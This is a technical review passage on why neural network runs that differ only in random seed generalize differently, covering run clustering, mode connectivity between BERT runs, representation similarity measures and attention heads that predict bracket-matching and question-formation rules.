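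Larger models can look worse on average because fewer of their runs succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks, average counting accuracy first fell and then rose. Accuracy among the runs that scored above 50% kept rising as width increased, so the initial fall came from a smaller share of successful runs.

### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

The clusters could be an artefact of strict scoring. The tests of counting and addition give no credit for an answer with any wrong digit. A network that gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets a whole 40-digit answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit the figure is 67%, and at 99.9% it is 96%. Runs with small, evenly spread differences in accuracy per digit could therefore look like two separate groups. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent capabilities were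 a "mirage" of this sort.

Zhao and colleagues checked with a score that has no pass mark. For each test example x, they found the token in the correct answer on which the network had the highest loss, then averaged that loss over all the examples:

error = average over x of maxᵢ ℓ(xᵢ)

Here ℓ(xᵢ) is the loss on token i given the correct tokens before it. Another measure was the lowest probability the network gave to any correct token. For addition, the two clusters remained visible on both measures. For counting, the failed runs were more spread out when measured by loss, so the evidence for two clusters is weaker there.

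A continuous score can still exaggerate differences, because any curved scale stretches some parts of the range and compresses others. The evidence for real clusters on the addition task is stronger because the clusters appear on three different scales.

### Qwen models with new upper layers

Zhao and colleagues then looked for clusters in larger language models. Training 80 of them from scratch would have cost too much, so they started from two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights in the final attention layer and in the output layer, which produces the token probabilities. They then trained all the weights on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

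They trained 80 copies for each mixture, or 20 when they varied the mixture for the larger model. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%.

| Model | MMLU share of training data | MMLU accuracy across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or more |

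The runs near 0% had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Many of the others had learned the format but did little better than guessing. These clusters separate runs that learned a skill from runs that did not, whereas in question formation each cluster follows a definite rule. The Qwen models also practised MMLU questions in training, so MMLU does not test their behaviour on an unfamiliar kind of data.

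The researchers applied Hartigan's dip test to the models' loss on MMLU to check whether the clusters at 10% were due to chance. The test finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two. Data from a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap as large as the one they found less than once in 1,000 times. This is evidence against a single peak, but it does not show how many clusters there are or what the runs in each have learned. The ordinary language-modelling loss across 80 seeds had one smooth peak, so the division did not extend to overall performance.

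The procedure only approximates retraining from scratch. All copies of a given size inherited their lower layers from the same pretrained model, which may have made them more alike than independently pretrained models would be. A random layer on top of trained ones is also an unusual starting point, and could cause failures that full pretraining would not. The experiment shows that clusters can form when a language model has to relearn a skill, but not how often they form in full pretraining.

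### Runs between the two rules

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the question-formation experiment with 80 seeds, and some of their networks differed by degree. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, the three-layer networks' stress-test scores formed a single peak at around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, while some scored 0%. The dip test, again run on loss instead of accuracy, rejected a single peak for question formation.

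The researchers suggest that three layers are too few to learn either rule fully. If so, adding layers makes each network more consistent but can make the runs differ more from one another. Two three-layer networks might disagree on scattered sentences, while two six-layer networks can give opposite answers to nearly every sentence in the stress test.

The 100 BERT runs on HANS look more like the three-layer networks, because their scores on sentences with swapped subjects and objects ranged widely, from 0% to 66%. BERT has the capacity to handle such sentences, so short training is a more plausible explanation than limited capacity. Longer training might separate the runs into groups, but they may instead have learned many partial rules for different constructions, in which case they would not divide cleanly.

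Fine-tuned vision models may also form clusters, as networks trained from scratch on artificial language can. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision models to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. Only the order of the training pictures varied between runs. In their best set-up, the models trained on abstract squiggles, and four of the five runs scored nearly 100% on three unfamiliar kinds of object. The fifth did substantially worse on all three. In another set-up the runs split three to two, but the remaining set-ups showed no such gap across all three tests. Five runs are too few to establish clusters, but scattered errors are unlikely to explain a gap that appears on all three tests. Li and colleagues found that small bracket classifiers can also form clusters.

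### What changes the odds

More training data of the right kind can raise the share of runs that learn a rule without ensuring that every run learns it. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, average accuracy on the stress test jumped from near 0% to about 80% when centre-embedded statements reached 10% of the copied statements. At that point, some runs still scored 0% while others scored 80% to 100%. Some runs followed the first-auxiliary rule even when every copied statement was centre-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these statements were not varied enough, which would fit Qin and colleagues' results on sentence structures.

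In an early version of the work, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) concluded that greater depth changes the chance of success, while greater width improves the runs that succeed. In the later counting results, however, widening the networks also changed the chance of success, at first lowering it.

Training settings also matter. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned models to detect false answers to questions, with 59 runs for each of 36 combinations of model and amount of data (2,124 runs in total). The seed also determined which examples each run drew from a larger pool. In one combination, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 scored below 0.70, several of them close to chance. Almost none of the runs scored the average of 0.884. For another model, Mistral-7B, the share of runs below 0.70 fell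 from 21% to 2% with longer training and a smaller learning rate, although other settings changed too.

These were failures on the task itself, so a developer could detect them with ordinary labelled test data rather than a stress test. But a few good runs are weak evidence that all runs will be good. Choi and colleagues calculate that five runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 37%, at 90% confidence. Lowering that limit below 10% takes 22 runs without a failure. Many studies of random seeds use only three or five runs, so they could easily miss a second cluster.

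### Evidence from full pretraining

The PolyPythias models, each trained with ten different seeds, allow a check that does not depend on replacing layers. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested these models on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned the task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs of smaller models had not learned it by the end of training. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the time varied between seeds.

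These results support the idea that scale improves the odds of success, but they are less informative about whether runs fall into distinct clusters. Baherwani and colleagues counted a run as successful if its most likely next token was correct, so every run either passed or failed, even if the runs differed only by degree. They also found that the probability of the correct token rose abruptly during training, which makes it less likely that runs improved gradually past the pass mark. A run that failed might still have succeeded with more training, so some differences between seeds may be differences in timing.

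To test what changed inside a model when it learned a task, the researchers also inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the improvement into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the gain, so learning where to attend seems to have been the main obstacle. The tasks were simple and the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether more complex abilities depend on chance in the same way.

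## Whether different behaviour shows in weights and representations

If two runs of one training procedure follow different rules on unfamiliar data, the difference must be in their weights. It is hard to find because the weights of any two runs also differ in many ways that do not affect their answers. Researchers have tried two methods that compare whole models. One averages the weights of two runs and checks whether the resulting model works. The other gives both runs the same inputs and compares their hidden layers. The 100 BERT runs are the main test case for both methods because they score almost the same on MNLI but vary widely on HANS.

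### Averaging two sets of weights

Let θ_A and θ_B be the complete sets of weights of two runs. Linear interpolation mixes them in some proportion α between 0 and 1:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. If the loss never rises along this line, the runs are linearly connected. If it does rise, there is a barrier between them. Its height is the largest amount by which the loss of the mixed model exceeds the same mixture of the two original losses:

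BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ_α) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

This measure can miss a barrier in the middle of the line, because mixing in a little of another run sometimes improves a model. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. It never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier height is zero, although there is a clear ridge between the two low points. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, therefore use the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any part of the line:

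CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ of BH(θ_β, θ_γ)

β and γ also lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the stretch between the two low points has a barrier of 0.15, so the convexity gap is 0.15. Juneja and colleagues say models share a basin when no weighted average of the models has a loss much higher than the same weighted average of their losses.

### Two groups among the BERT runs

Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap between every pair of the 100 BERT runs, using the loss on 512 MNLI examples at 11 points along the line between them. A clustering algorithm then divided the runs into groups of 88 and 12. Generally, runs in the same group were well connected, and barriers separated runs in different groups.

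The groups also behaved differently on HANS, which the clustering had not used. On non-entailed pairs with lexical overlap, such as those with subject and object swapped, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group 9.6%. None of the 12 runs in the smaller group scored above about 16%. On the constituent pairs, however, the runs that did well tended to be in the smaller group. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group is aware of syntax, which it needs to recognise clauses and so apply the constituent heuristic. They describe the smaller group as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

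These descriptions are only approximate. Every constituent pair in HANS also has complete lexical overlap, so a run that judged sentences only by their words would get all the non-entailed constituent pairs wrong too and have no advantage on them. The larger group still gave the heuristic's answer to about 70% of the hard overlap pairs. The clustering therefore reflects a real difference in behaviour, but neither group follows a simple rule consistently.

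Most of the variation on HANS also lies within the larger group. The standard deviation of its overlap scores is 11 points, compared with 12 for all 100 runs. The published means and standard deviations imply that group membership accounts for about 29% of the variance between runs. Juneja and colleagues note that the relationship is continuous, since runs in the larger group near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller group. If the two groups are real, they explain part of the difference between the BERT runs, but most of it is a matter of degree.

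Juneja and colleagues found that a run's position relative to the two groups predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum, meaning how much a small change to the weights raises the loss. This counts against the rival explanation that the weaker runs lie in sharper minima.

### Paraphrases and the in-distribution caveat

The same method found two groups among 100 BERT runs fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of 400,000 question pairs labelled as duplicates or not. The stress test, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged. For instance, "Is Ann taller than Bob?" and "Is Bob taller than Ann?" use the same words but have different meanings. The table gives the mean for each group, with the standard deviation in brackets. The F1 score penalises both missed duplicates and non-duplicates marked as duplicates.

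| Test | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap, in standard deviations of the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy (%) | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) | 2.5 |
| HANS, non-entailed overlap pairs (%) | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) | 1.9 |
| QQP F1 | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) | 7.0 |
| PAWS-QQP F1 | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) | 2.4 |

On both tasks, the smaller group also does slightly worse on ordinary test data, so the groups might differ in general quality, with weaker generalization as one effect. Juneja and colleagues take this possibility seriously but point out that, among the MNLI runs, the best run in the smaller group is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's mean on HANS and only 1.0 below it on MNLI itself. They also note that runs which resist the constituent heuristic tend to do worse on MNLI, so the groups don't simply separate good runs from bad ones.

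Relative to the spread between runs, the groups' means differ more in-distribution than on the stress test, which supports the sceptic. On QQP, Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that in-distribution performance predicts the convexity gap better than performance on PAWS-QQP does. They suggest that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the groups. Part of the in-distribution gap may be an artefact, because they measured barriers and in-distribution scores on the same validation set.

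A third task provides weak evidence in the other direction. Of 48 runs trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one was separated from the others by large barriers. Its in-distribution score was average, but it scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources. A single run is not enough to establish a pattern, though.

### Whether training traps a run

Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP runs at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether runs settle in separate minima or just stop training too early. Runs near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but runs near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre, so the runs became more firmly divided as training went on. This counts against the idea that every weak run was slowly moving towards the better solution. However, fine-tuning lasted only three passes through the data, so the result does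 not rule out a change much later.

Juneja and colleagues found a bent path between a run that did well on HANS and one that did badly, with nearly constant MNLI loss along it, so the groups are not strictly isolated minima. Performance on HANS got worse towards the middle of the path. A large connected region of weights therefore fits MNLI about equally well, including many models that generalize worse than the better of the two runs. Gradient descent may still keep a run where it is, because it follows the local slope rather than searching for such paths.

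The division also depends on the training procedure. RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size between runs but no clear groups. With BERT, the groups largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the rest. Training only that layer has no separate local minima, so every run should begin the second stage from nearly the same place. This suggests that the random initial output layer contributes to the division.

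### Planted cues in image classifiers

Juneja and colleagues could only infer from HANS scores what each run relied on. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues controlled what networks relied on by adding a cue to the training images. In one dataset, they added a small coloured box to each CIFAR-10 picture, whose position depended on the picture's category, so a network could classify the picture by the object or by the position of the box. Networks trained with boxes in every picture relied on them, and networks trained without boxes ignored them.

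Their definition of similarity starts from an intervention on the data. A network is invariant to an attribute, such as the position of the box, if its expected loss stays the same when the attribute takes random values. Writing I(θ) for the set of attributes to which the network with weights θ is invariant, two networks are "mechanistically similar" if

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂)

This tests what a network responds to, so it is closer to comparing generalization rules than comparing mechanisms in the sense of internal computation. A clock network and a pizza network that both add correctly would count as similar, because both respond to each of the two numbers.

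Lubana and colleagues then looked for paths between networks that relied on the box and networks that ignored it. They found a simple curve along which the loss on pictures with boxes stayed low, but no such straight line, even after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. Accuracy on altered pictures did not stay the same along the curve, so the networks on it differed in what they relied on.

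This experiment tests whether a known difference in behaviour leaves a barrier between two sets of weights. It does not measure how much runs differ by seed, because the networks had different training data.

### What has a proof and what is a conjecture

Lubana and colleagues prove that a path of low loss connects any two large enough networks that fit the training data perfectly, even if they rely on different features. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Simsek and colleagues, which shows that, for any dataset, all perfect solutions lie on one connected surface when each layer has at least one more neuron than the task requires.

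The reason is easiest to see in a network with many spare neurons. One half of the network can recognise objects while the other half recognises boxes. The output can then shift gradually from relying on the first half to relying on the second. Both halves are right on every training picture, so any mixture of them is right too, and the loss stays at zero. On a picture whose box is in the wrong place, the halves disagree, so the answer changes at some point during the shift.

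The claim about straight lines is a conjecture that two networks must have different invariances if no straight path of low loss joins them, even after allowing for rearrangements of the weights that leave the function unchanged. Lubana and colleagues present this as a demonstrated result in their abstract but call it a conjecture in the text. They argue that it holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer. In that setting they prove the reverse implication, that if two networks rely on features of different complexity, they cannot be linearly connected, however their neurons are reordered.

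Their main evidence for the conjecture comes from fine-tuning. They trained networks on pictures with boxes, then fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one became invariant to the box.

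Lubana and colleagues then built a fine-tuning method to create a barrier. One part of its loss pushes the new weights away from any straight, low-loss path to the old ones. A second part makes the network represent pictures similarly whether or not they contain the box. They used 2,500 pictures without boxes to fine-tune networks originally trained on data with boxes in 60% of the pictures.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy without a box (%) | Accuracy with a randomly placed box (%) | Answers that follow the box when the picture is replaced (%) |
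|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Both new parts | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| Without the barrier part | 75.8 | 69.3 | 24.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the network almost completely dependent on the box, although its accuracy on clean pictures did not reveal this. The full method reduced the box's influence to chance level, about 10% with ten categories. But the third row shows that most of the improvement did not require a barrier. The barrier mattered more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with a random cue was 36.4% with the barrier part and 17.5% without it.

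A barrier alone can also produce the wrong kind of change. In another dataset, the cue was a picture of clothing beside the main picture. A network trained with the barrier part but not the second part classified 74.2% of pictures correctly without the cue and only 40.4% with a correct cue. It had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the right answer, so it still relied on the cue even though a barrier now separated its weights from the original ones.

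### Barriers between identical functions

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a barrier between them. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes the absolute value of x:

f(x) = ReLU(u₁x) + ReLU(u₂x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With (u₁, u₂) = (1, −1), the first neuron is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. With (−1, 1), the neurons have swapped roles and the function is unchanged. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), which makes the output zero for every input. The barrier exists only because the neurons are in a different order in the two networks.

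Two models can also behave differently with no barrier between them. In the model with two weights, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give opposite answers at the input (1, −1), yet every point on the line between them has zero training loss. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions. A barrier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to behave differently.

Reordering neurons solves the problem in the absolute-value network, but transformers allow more rearrangements. For example, one can rotate the coordinates of the representation that passes from layer to layer and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Lubana and colleagues had expected symmetries other than reordering to matter little for trained networks. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found that barriers between independently trained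 transformers often remained after reordering. When they also allowed rotations and the mixing of attention heads, they found straight paths with little or no barrier between GPT-2 models and between image transformers. For those models, the original barriers came largely from differences in how the weights were arranged.

Such alignments do not always succeed. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), models with entirely new initial weights were linearly connected on small datasets, but not on ImageNet or several large text datasets, despite an extensive search over orderings of the attention heads. Either the solutions to larger tasks really differ, or the search missed a rearrangement that would have matched them. A failed search cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the conjecture is hard to test.

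Rearranged neurons are a less likely explanation for the barriers between the BERT runs. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), models typically become linearly connected either by sharing the early part of training or by having their weights aligned. The BERT runs share all of pretraining, so their neurons should already correspond. When Juneja and colleagues applied an alignment algorithm to the neurons within each attention head, it left their order unchanged, though they did not test rotations.

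### Distances between representations

The second method compares what the models compute on particular inputs. For a given layer of each model, a researcher records every neuron's activity on the same n inputs in a matrix with one row per neuron. A distance between two such matrices should be unaffected by irrelevant differences, such as the order of the neurons, but sensitive to differences that affect behaviour. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether three common distances meet these requirements.

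The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one matrix, A, to fit the other, B, as closely as possible and measures what remains:

min over rotations R of ‖B − RA‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the rotations include reflections. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether the two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. As a distance, its linear version is

1 − ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖)

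The third distance, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), finds pairs of directions in the two layers whose activity is as correlated as possible and takes a weighted average of those correlations.

Each distance is insensitive to different changes. Suppose a layer varies along two independent directions with strengths 10 and 1, and we delete the weaker direction. The CKA distance between the old and new layers is only 0.00005, because its formula depends on the fourth powers of the strengths. The Procrustes distance, after the usual scaling, is about 0.01. If the weak direction carried the information about which noun is the subject, the CKA distance would barely reflect the loss. Ding and colleagues found a similar problem in the last layer of a BERT model. They had to delete 97% of the layer's directions, starting with the weakest, before the CKA distance from the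 original layer exceeded the distance between two pretraining seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the layer had fallen from 80% to 63% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

PWCCA, by contrast, was sensitive to the seed. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of a model trained with another seed than from any other layer in its own network. This sensitivity is a fault only if the seed makes no real difference, and models trained with different seeds can behave differently on HANS.

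Ding and colleagues therefore compared each distance with behaviour. They took the BERT run with the highest accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS and measured its distance from every other run on ordinary MNLI sentences. They calculated the rank correlation between that distance and the gap in HANS accuracy, averaged over the 12 layers. They repeated this with other models and stress tests.

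| Stress test | Models and what differs | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, non-entailed overlap pairs | 100 BERT-base, fine-tuning seed | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms | 100 BERT-medium, both seeds | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numerical reasoning | 100 BERT-medium, both seeds | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 100 ResNet-14, training seed | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

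The first row shows that in-distribution representations contain information about out-of-distribution behaviour. It does not let a developer predict that behaviour without a stress test, because Ding and colleagues needed HANS to choose the reference run. Distance from an arbitrary run would not show which of the two runs generalizes better.

The other correlations are weak or close to zero. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because accuracy varied less on those tests, or because differences from pretraining hid the relevant ones. Separately pretrained models differ in many ways unrelated to antonyms, and a single distance combines them all.

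### Where the BERT runs diverge

A distance can also help locate where in the network two runs differ. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the ten BERT runs that did best on the hard overlap pairs with the ten that did worst. They used stitching, which feeds the output of one run's early layers directly into the later layers of another. If the combined model still works, the later layers can use the other run's representation.

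Stitching any two runs together at an early layer barely affected MNLI accuracy. When the stitch came after about three-quarters of the layers, combinations within the top ten or within the bottom ten still worked, but those that mixed the two sets lost significant accuracy. CKA also showed the two sets diverging only in the late layers.

Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs develop generally useful features and diverge only in their final layers, where some memorize a heuristic and others use syntax. The evidence for a late divergence is good, partly because stitching intervenes on the model rather than just measuring a correlation. Their account of what the late layers do goes beyond what the experiment shows. The early layers may match simply because every run started from the same pretrained model. The late layers of the two sets of runs might also contain the same information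 in different coordinates. Training a small layer between the two stitched halves could test this second possibility, and Brown and colleagues did so for other models but not for the BERT runs.

Their comparison also leaves out the 80 runs in the middle. They did not try to recover the groups automatically from stitching or CKA, so their results do not show whether the late layers fall into two types or vary continuously.

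To identify the computation, researchers would have to intervene on individual parts of those layers, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for a single BERT run. The runs in Juneja and colleagues' smaller group may lack the attention heads that support better generalization, have them but rely on them less, or do something else, and any of these could produce the same barrier. Repeating Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment on runs from both groups would show which is true.

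### Similarity measures on the ReSi benchmark

Ding and colleagues' results raise the question of whether a measure that works for one set of models will work for another. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built the *ReSi* benchmark to find out. It applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of its six tests use models that differ only in their training seed. These tests compare all 45 pairs in each set of ten models to check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy, or in their answers to individual inputs.

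No measure did well everywhere. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Another test checked whether measures could distinguish groups of models that differed in how closely a planted shortcut had matched the labels in training. In the published example for images, CKA scored a perfect 1.00. For BERT, it scored 0.38 and the best measure only 0.64. The measures thus did poorly in the setting most like HANS, where a language model may have learned a shortcut.

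Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, argue that comparing one layer at a time is part of the problem. Their method turns each layer into a table of probabilities for moving from one input to another, which are higher when the layer represents the two inputs as similar. They multiply the tables of several layers to get one table for the whole network, then compare networks' tables using CKA or a related measure, distance correlation. The table below gives rank correlations on the two seed tests for BERT and the larger SmolLM2, both trained to judge whether film reviews are positive.

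| Measure | BERT, accuracy | BERT, outputs | SmolLM2, accuracy | SmolLM2, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | – | – |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Rank similarity (compares nearest neighbours) | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Several layers, CKA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Several layers, distance correlation | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

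PWCCA has a negative correlation here, although it tracked HANS accuracy best in Ding and colleagues' experiment, which also used BERT. The new measures are the best in three of the four columns. They also do better on the stress tests where earlier measures did poorly. The several-layer version of CKA reached 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numerical reasoning, compared with previous bests of 0.24 and 0.12.

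Layers spread across the network worked best for differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for differences in outputs. Someone with no labelled data would not know which to choose. The 45 pairs also come from only ten models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 45 independent comparisons.

For image classifiers, correlations between measures of internals and differences in accuracy remain low. The best of the measures that Khandait and Gerken compared reached 0.38 for ResNet-18, but only 0.18 for ResNet-101 and 0.19 for VGG19. Jordan's results suggest that this may be because the accuracies of well-trained image classifiers differ mainly due to noise from a finite test set, which would leave little real difference in quality to detect.

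A measure can also score low because it detects something real that the benchmark does not count. ReSi scores measures against the models' behaviour or training, but Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models with identical behaviour may still work differently inside. A measure that correctly detected such a difference would score lower.

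## Whether internals predict how a model will generalize

Comparing whole models can show that two runs differ internally, but not which rule either one follows. A researcher who knows the candidate rules can look for a part of the network that only one of them would need. Li and colleagues tried this on the bracket task, using the networks' activity on familiar strings to predict how the same networks would label unfamiliar ones.

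### A string that separates the rules

Read a string from left to right, adding one for every opening bracket and subtracting one for every closing bracket. The running total is the depth. For ))(( it goes as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ) | ) | ( | ( |
| Depth | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts any string whose depth ends at zero, so it accepts ))((. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below zero, so it rejects ))(( at the first bracket, which has no opening bracket to close.

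The training strings fit both rules, so the stress test uses 1,000 strings like ))((, on which the rules disagree. Li and colleagues scored answers by the nesting rule, so a network that always follows that rule gets 100% and one that always follows the counting rule gets 0%.

### 270 networks in three clusters

They trained transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They ran each of the 18 combinations 15 times, pairing five sets of initial weights with three data orders. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind seen in training.

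On the stress test, the networks formed three clusters. One followed the counting rule and another tended to follow the nesting rule. The third accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. This shortcut scores about 55% because that share of the test strings begins with a closing bracket.

The first-bracket shortcut appeared only on out-of-distribution strings. It would mislabel half of the invalid strings in the training data, yet these networks labelled almost all of those correctly. All 18 networks in the cluster had one layer and no weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same phase earlier in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from earlier in training, and that the network learns to override it on familiar strings, while weight decay normally removes it.

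Networks in the counting cluster followed their rule more consistently than those in the nesting cluster. Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule on every test string, but only three followed the nesting rule on every string, and only 28 followed it on at least 90%. Depth had a large effect. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks usually favored it, and three-layer networks varied the most.

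### Heads that track depth

A network that nests has to notice when the depth falls below zero, while a network that counts needs only the final total. Li and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that separate the positions below zero from the rest. They examined attention from the marker at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. If a(j) is the attention to position j and d(j) is the depth there, a head tracks depth on a string when some threshold t exists such that

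a(j) ≥ t exactly when d(j) < 0

or the same with the condition reversed, so that the head favours the positions at zero or above. A "hierarchical head" does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

Nearly all of these heads are one of two types. A violation-detecting head attends more to positions below zero, which are the first three brackets in ))((. A sign-matching head attends more to positions on the same side of zero as the end of the string. In ))((, that is the last bracket, because the string ends at zero, which counts as non-negative. The two types behave alike on strings that end below zero.

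Of the networks that had hierarchical heads on familiar data, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads.

### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those that had a hierarchical head on familiar data scored above 50% on the stress test. But only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had such a head. This is unsurprising, because Wen and colleagues had already found that transformers can handle nested brackets with uniform attention.

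Li and colleagues then tested the prediction on networks they had set aside. The table shows each predictor's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random network from the nesting cluster above a random network from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
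| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The first column overstates how well the heads predict differences between seeds. It includes one-layer networks, which never have hierarchical heads and never nest, so part of the 0.85 comes from distinguishing shallow networks from deep ones. The training settings alone predict generalization better than the heads do.

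In the second column, the test networks in each group have the same depth and weight decay. They differ only in seed and number of heads, and the number of heads had no detectable effect on the rule. The 0.73 is therefore the better estimate of how well a hierarchical head separates runs of nearly the same procedure. The training settings could hardly have predicted the rule better than chance here, so their drop to 0.54 is only weak evidence that the heads are the better predictor.

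The statistics in the middle row, such as the largest attention weight and the average position that a head attends to, do not refer to depth, but they predict the rule as well as the hierarchical heads do. The heads also give a reason to expect a connection between a network's internals and its rule in advance, whereas someone using the general statistics must first learn that connection from networks whose behaviour on the stress test is already known.

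### What happens without the heads

To test whether the networks relied on these attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all the tokens available to it. Networks with violation-detecting heads became less accurate by the nesting rule, as expected if those heads help apply it. Networks with sign-matching heads became more accurate by that rule, so these heads seemed to interfere with nesting even though their presence was correlated with it across the population.

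Flattening every head at once could have disrupted something else, so the researchers also ablated heads one at a time and replaced attention patterns with their averages. The effects were in the same direction, although ablating single heads had smaller effects.

This contrast appears when Li and colleagues classify the heads by their behaviour on the stress test. When they instead classify them by their behaviour on familiar strings, which the predictions use, ablating heads of either type tends to lower nesting accuracy. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation-detecting on the stress test. The experiment therefore shows that a head can accompany a rule without supporting it, but the heads that predicted the nesting rule may often have supported it.

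Ablating these heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, and a network's change in accuracy on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change on the stress test. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar data but fail elsewhere. A low correlation would also be expected because the changes on familiar strings were so small, averaging five of the 1,000 validation strings. A researcher who ablated these heads and checked only familiar data could wrongly conclude that the heads did not matter.

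### Seventy-nine question-forming networks

The revised study adds 79 six-layer transformers trained on question formation. They share the same architecture and training settings, so they isolate the effect of the seed better than the bracket networks do. All of them perfectly form questions like those in training.

Here the relevant head sits in one of the first three layers. When the network is about to begin the question, this head gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary, in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. It identified networks that followed the main-auxiliary rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, which implies roughly these counts:

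| | Mostly main-auxiliary rule | Mostly first-auxiliary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

About 67% of all the networks followed the main-auxiliary rule. The share was 76% among networks with the head and 40% among those without it, so the head's absence is more informative than its presence. On networks held out from the fit, using the head to predict whether a network followed the rule gave an AUROC of 0.76.

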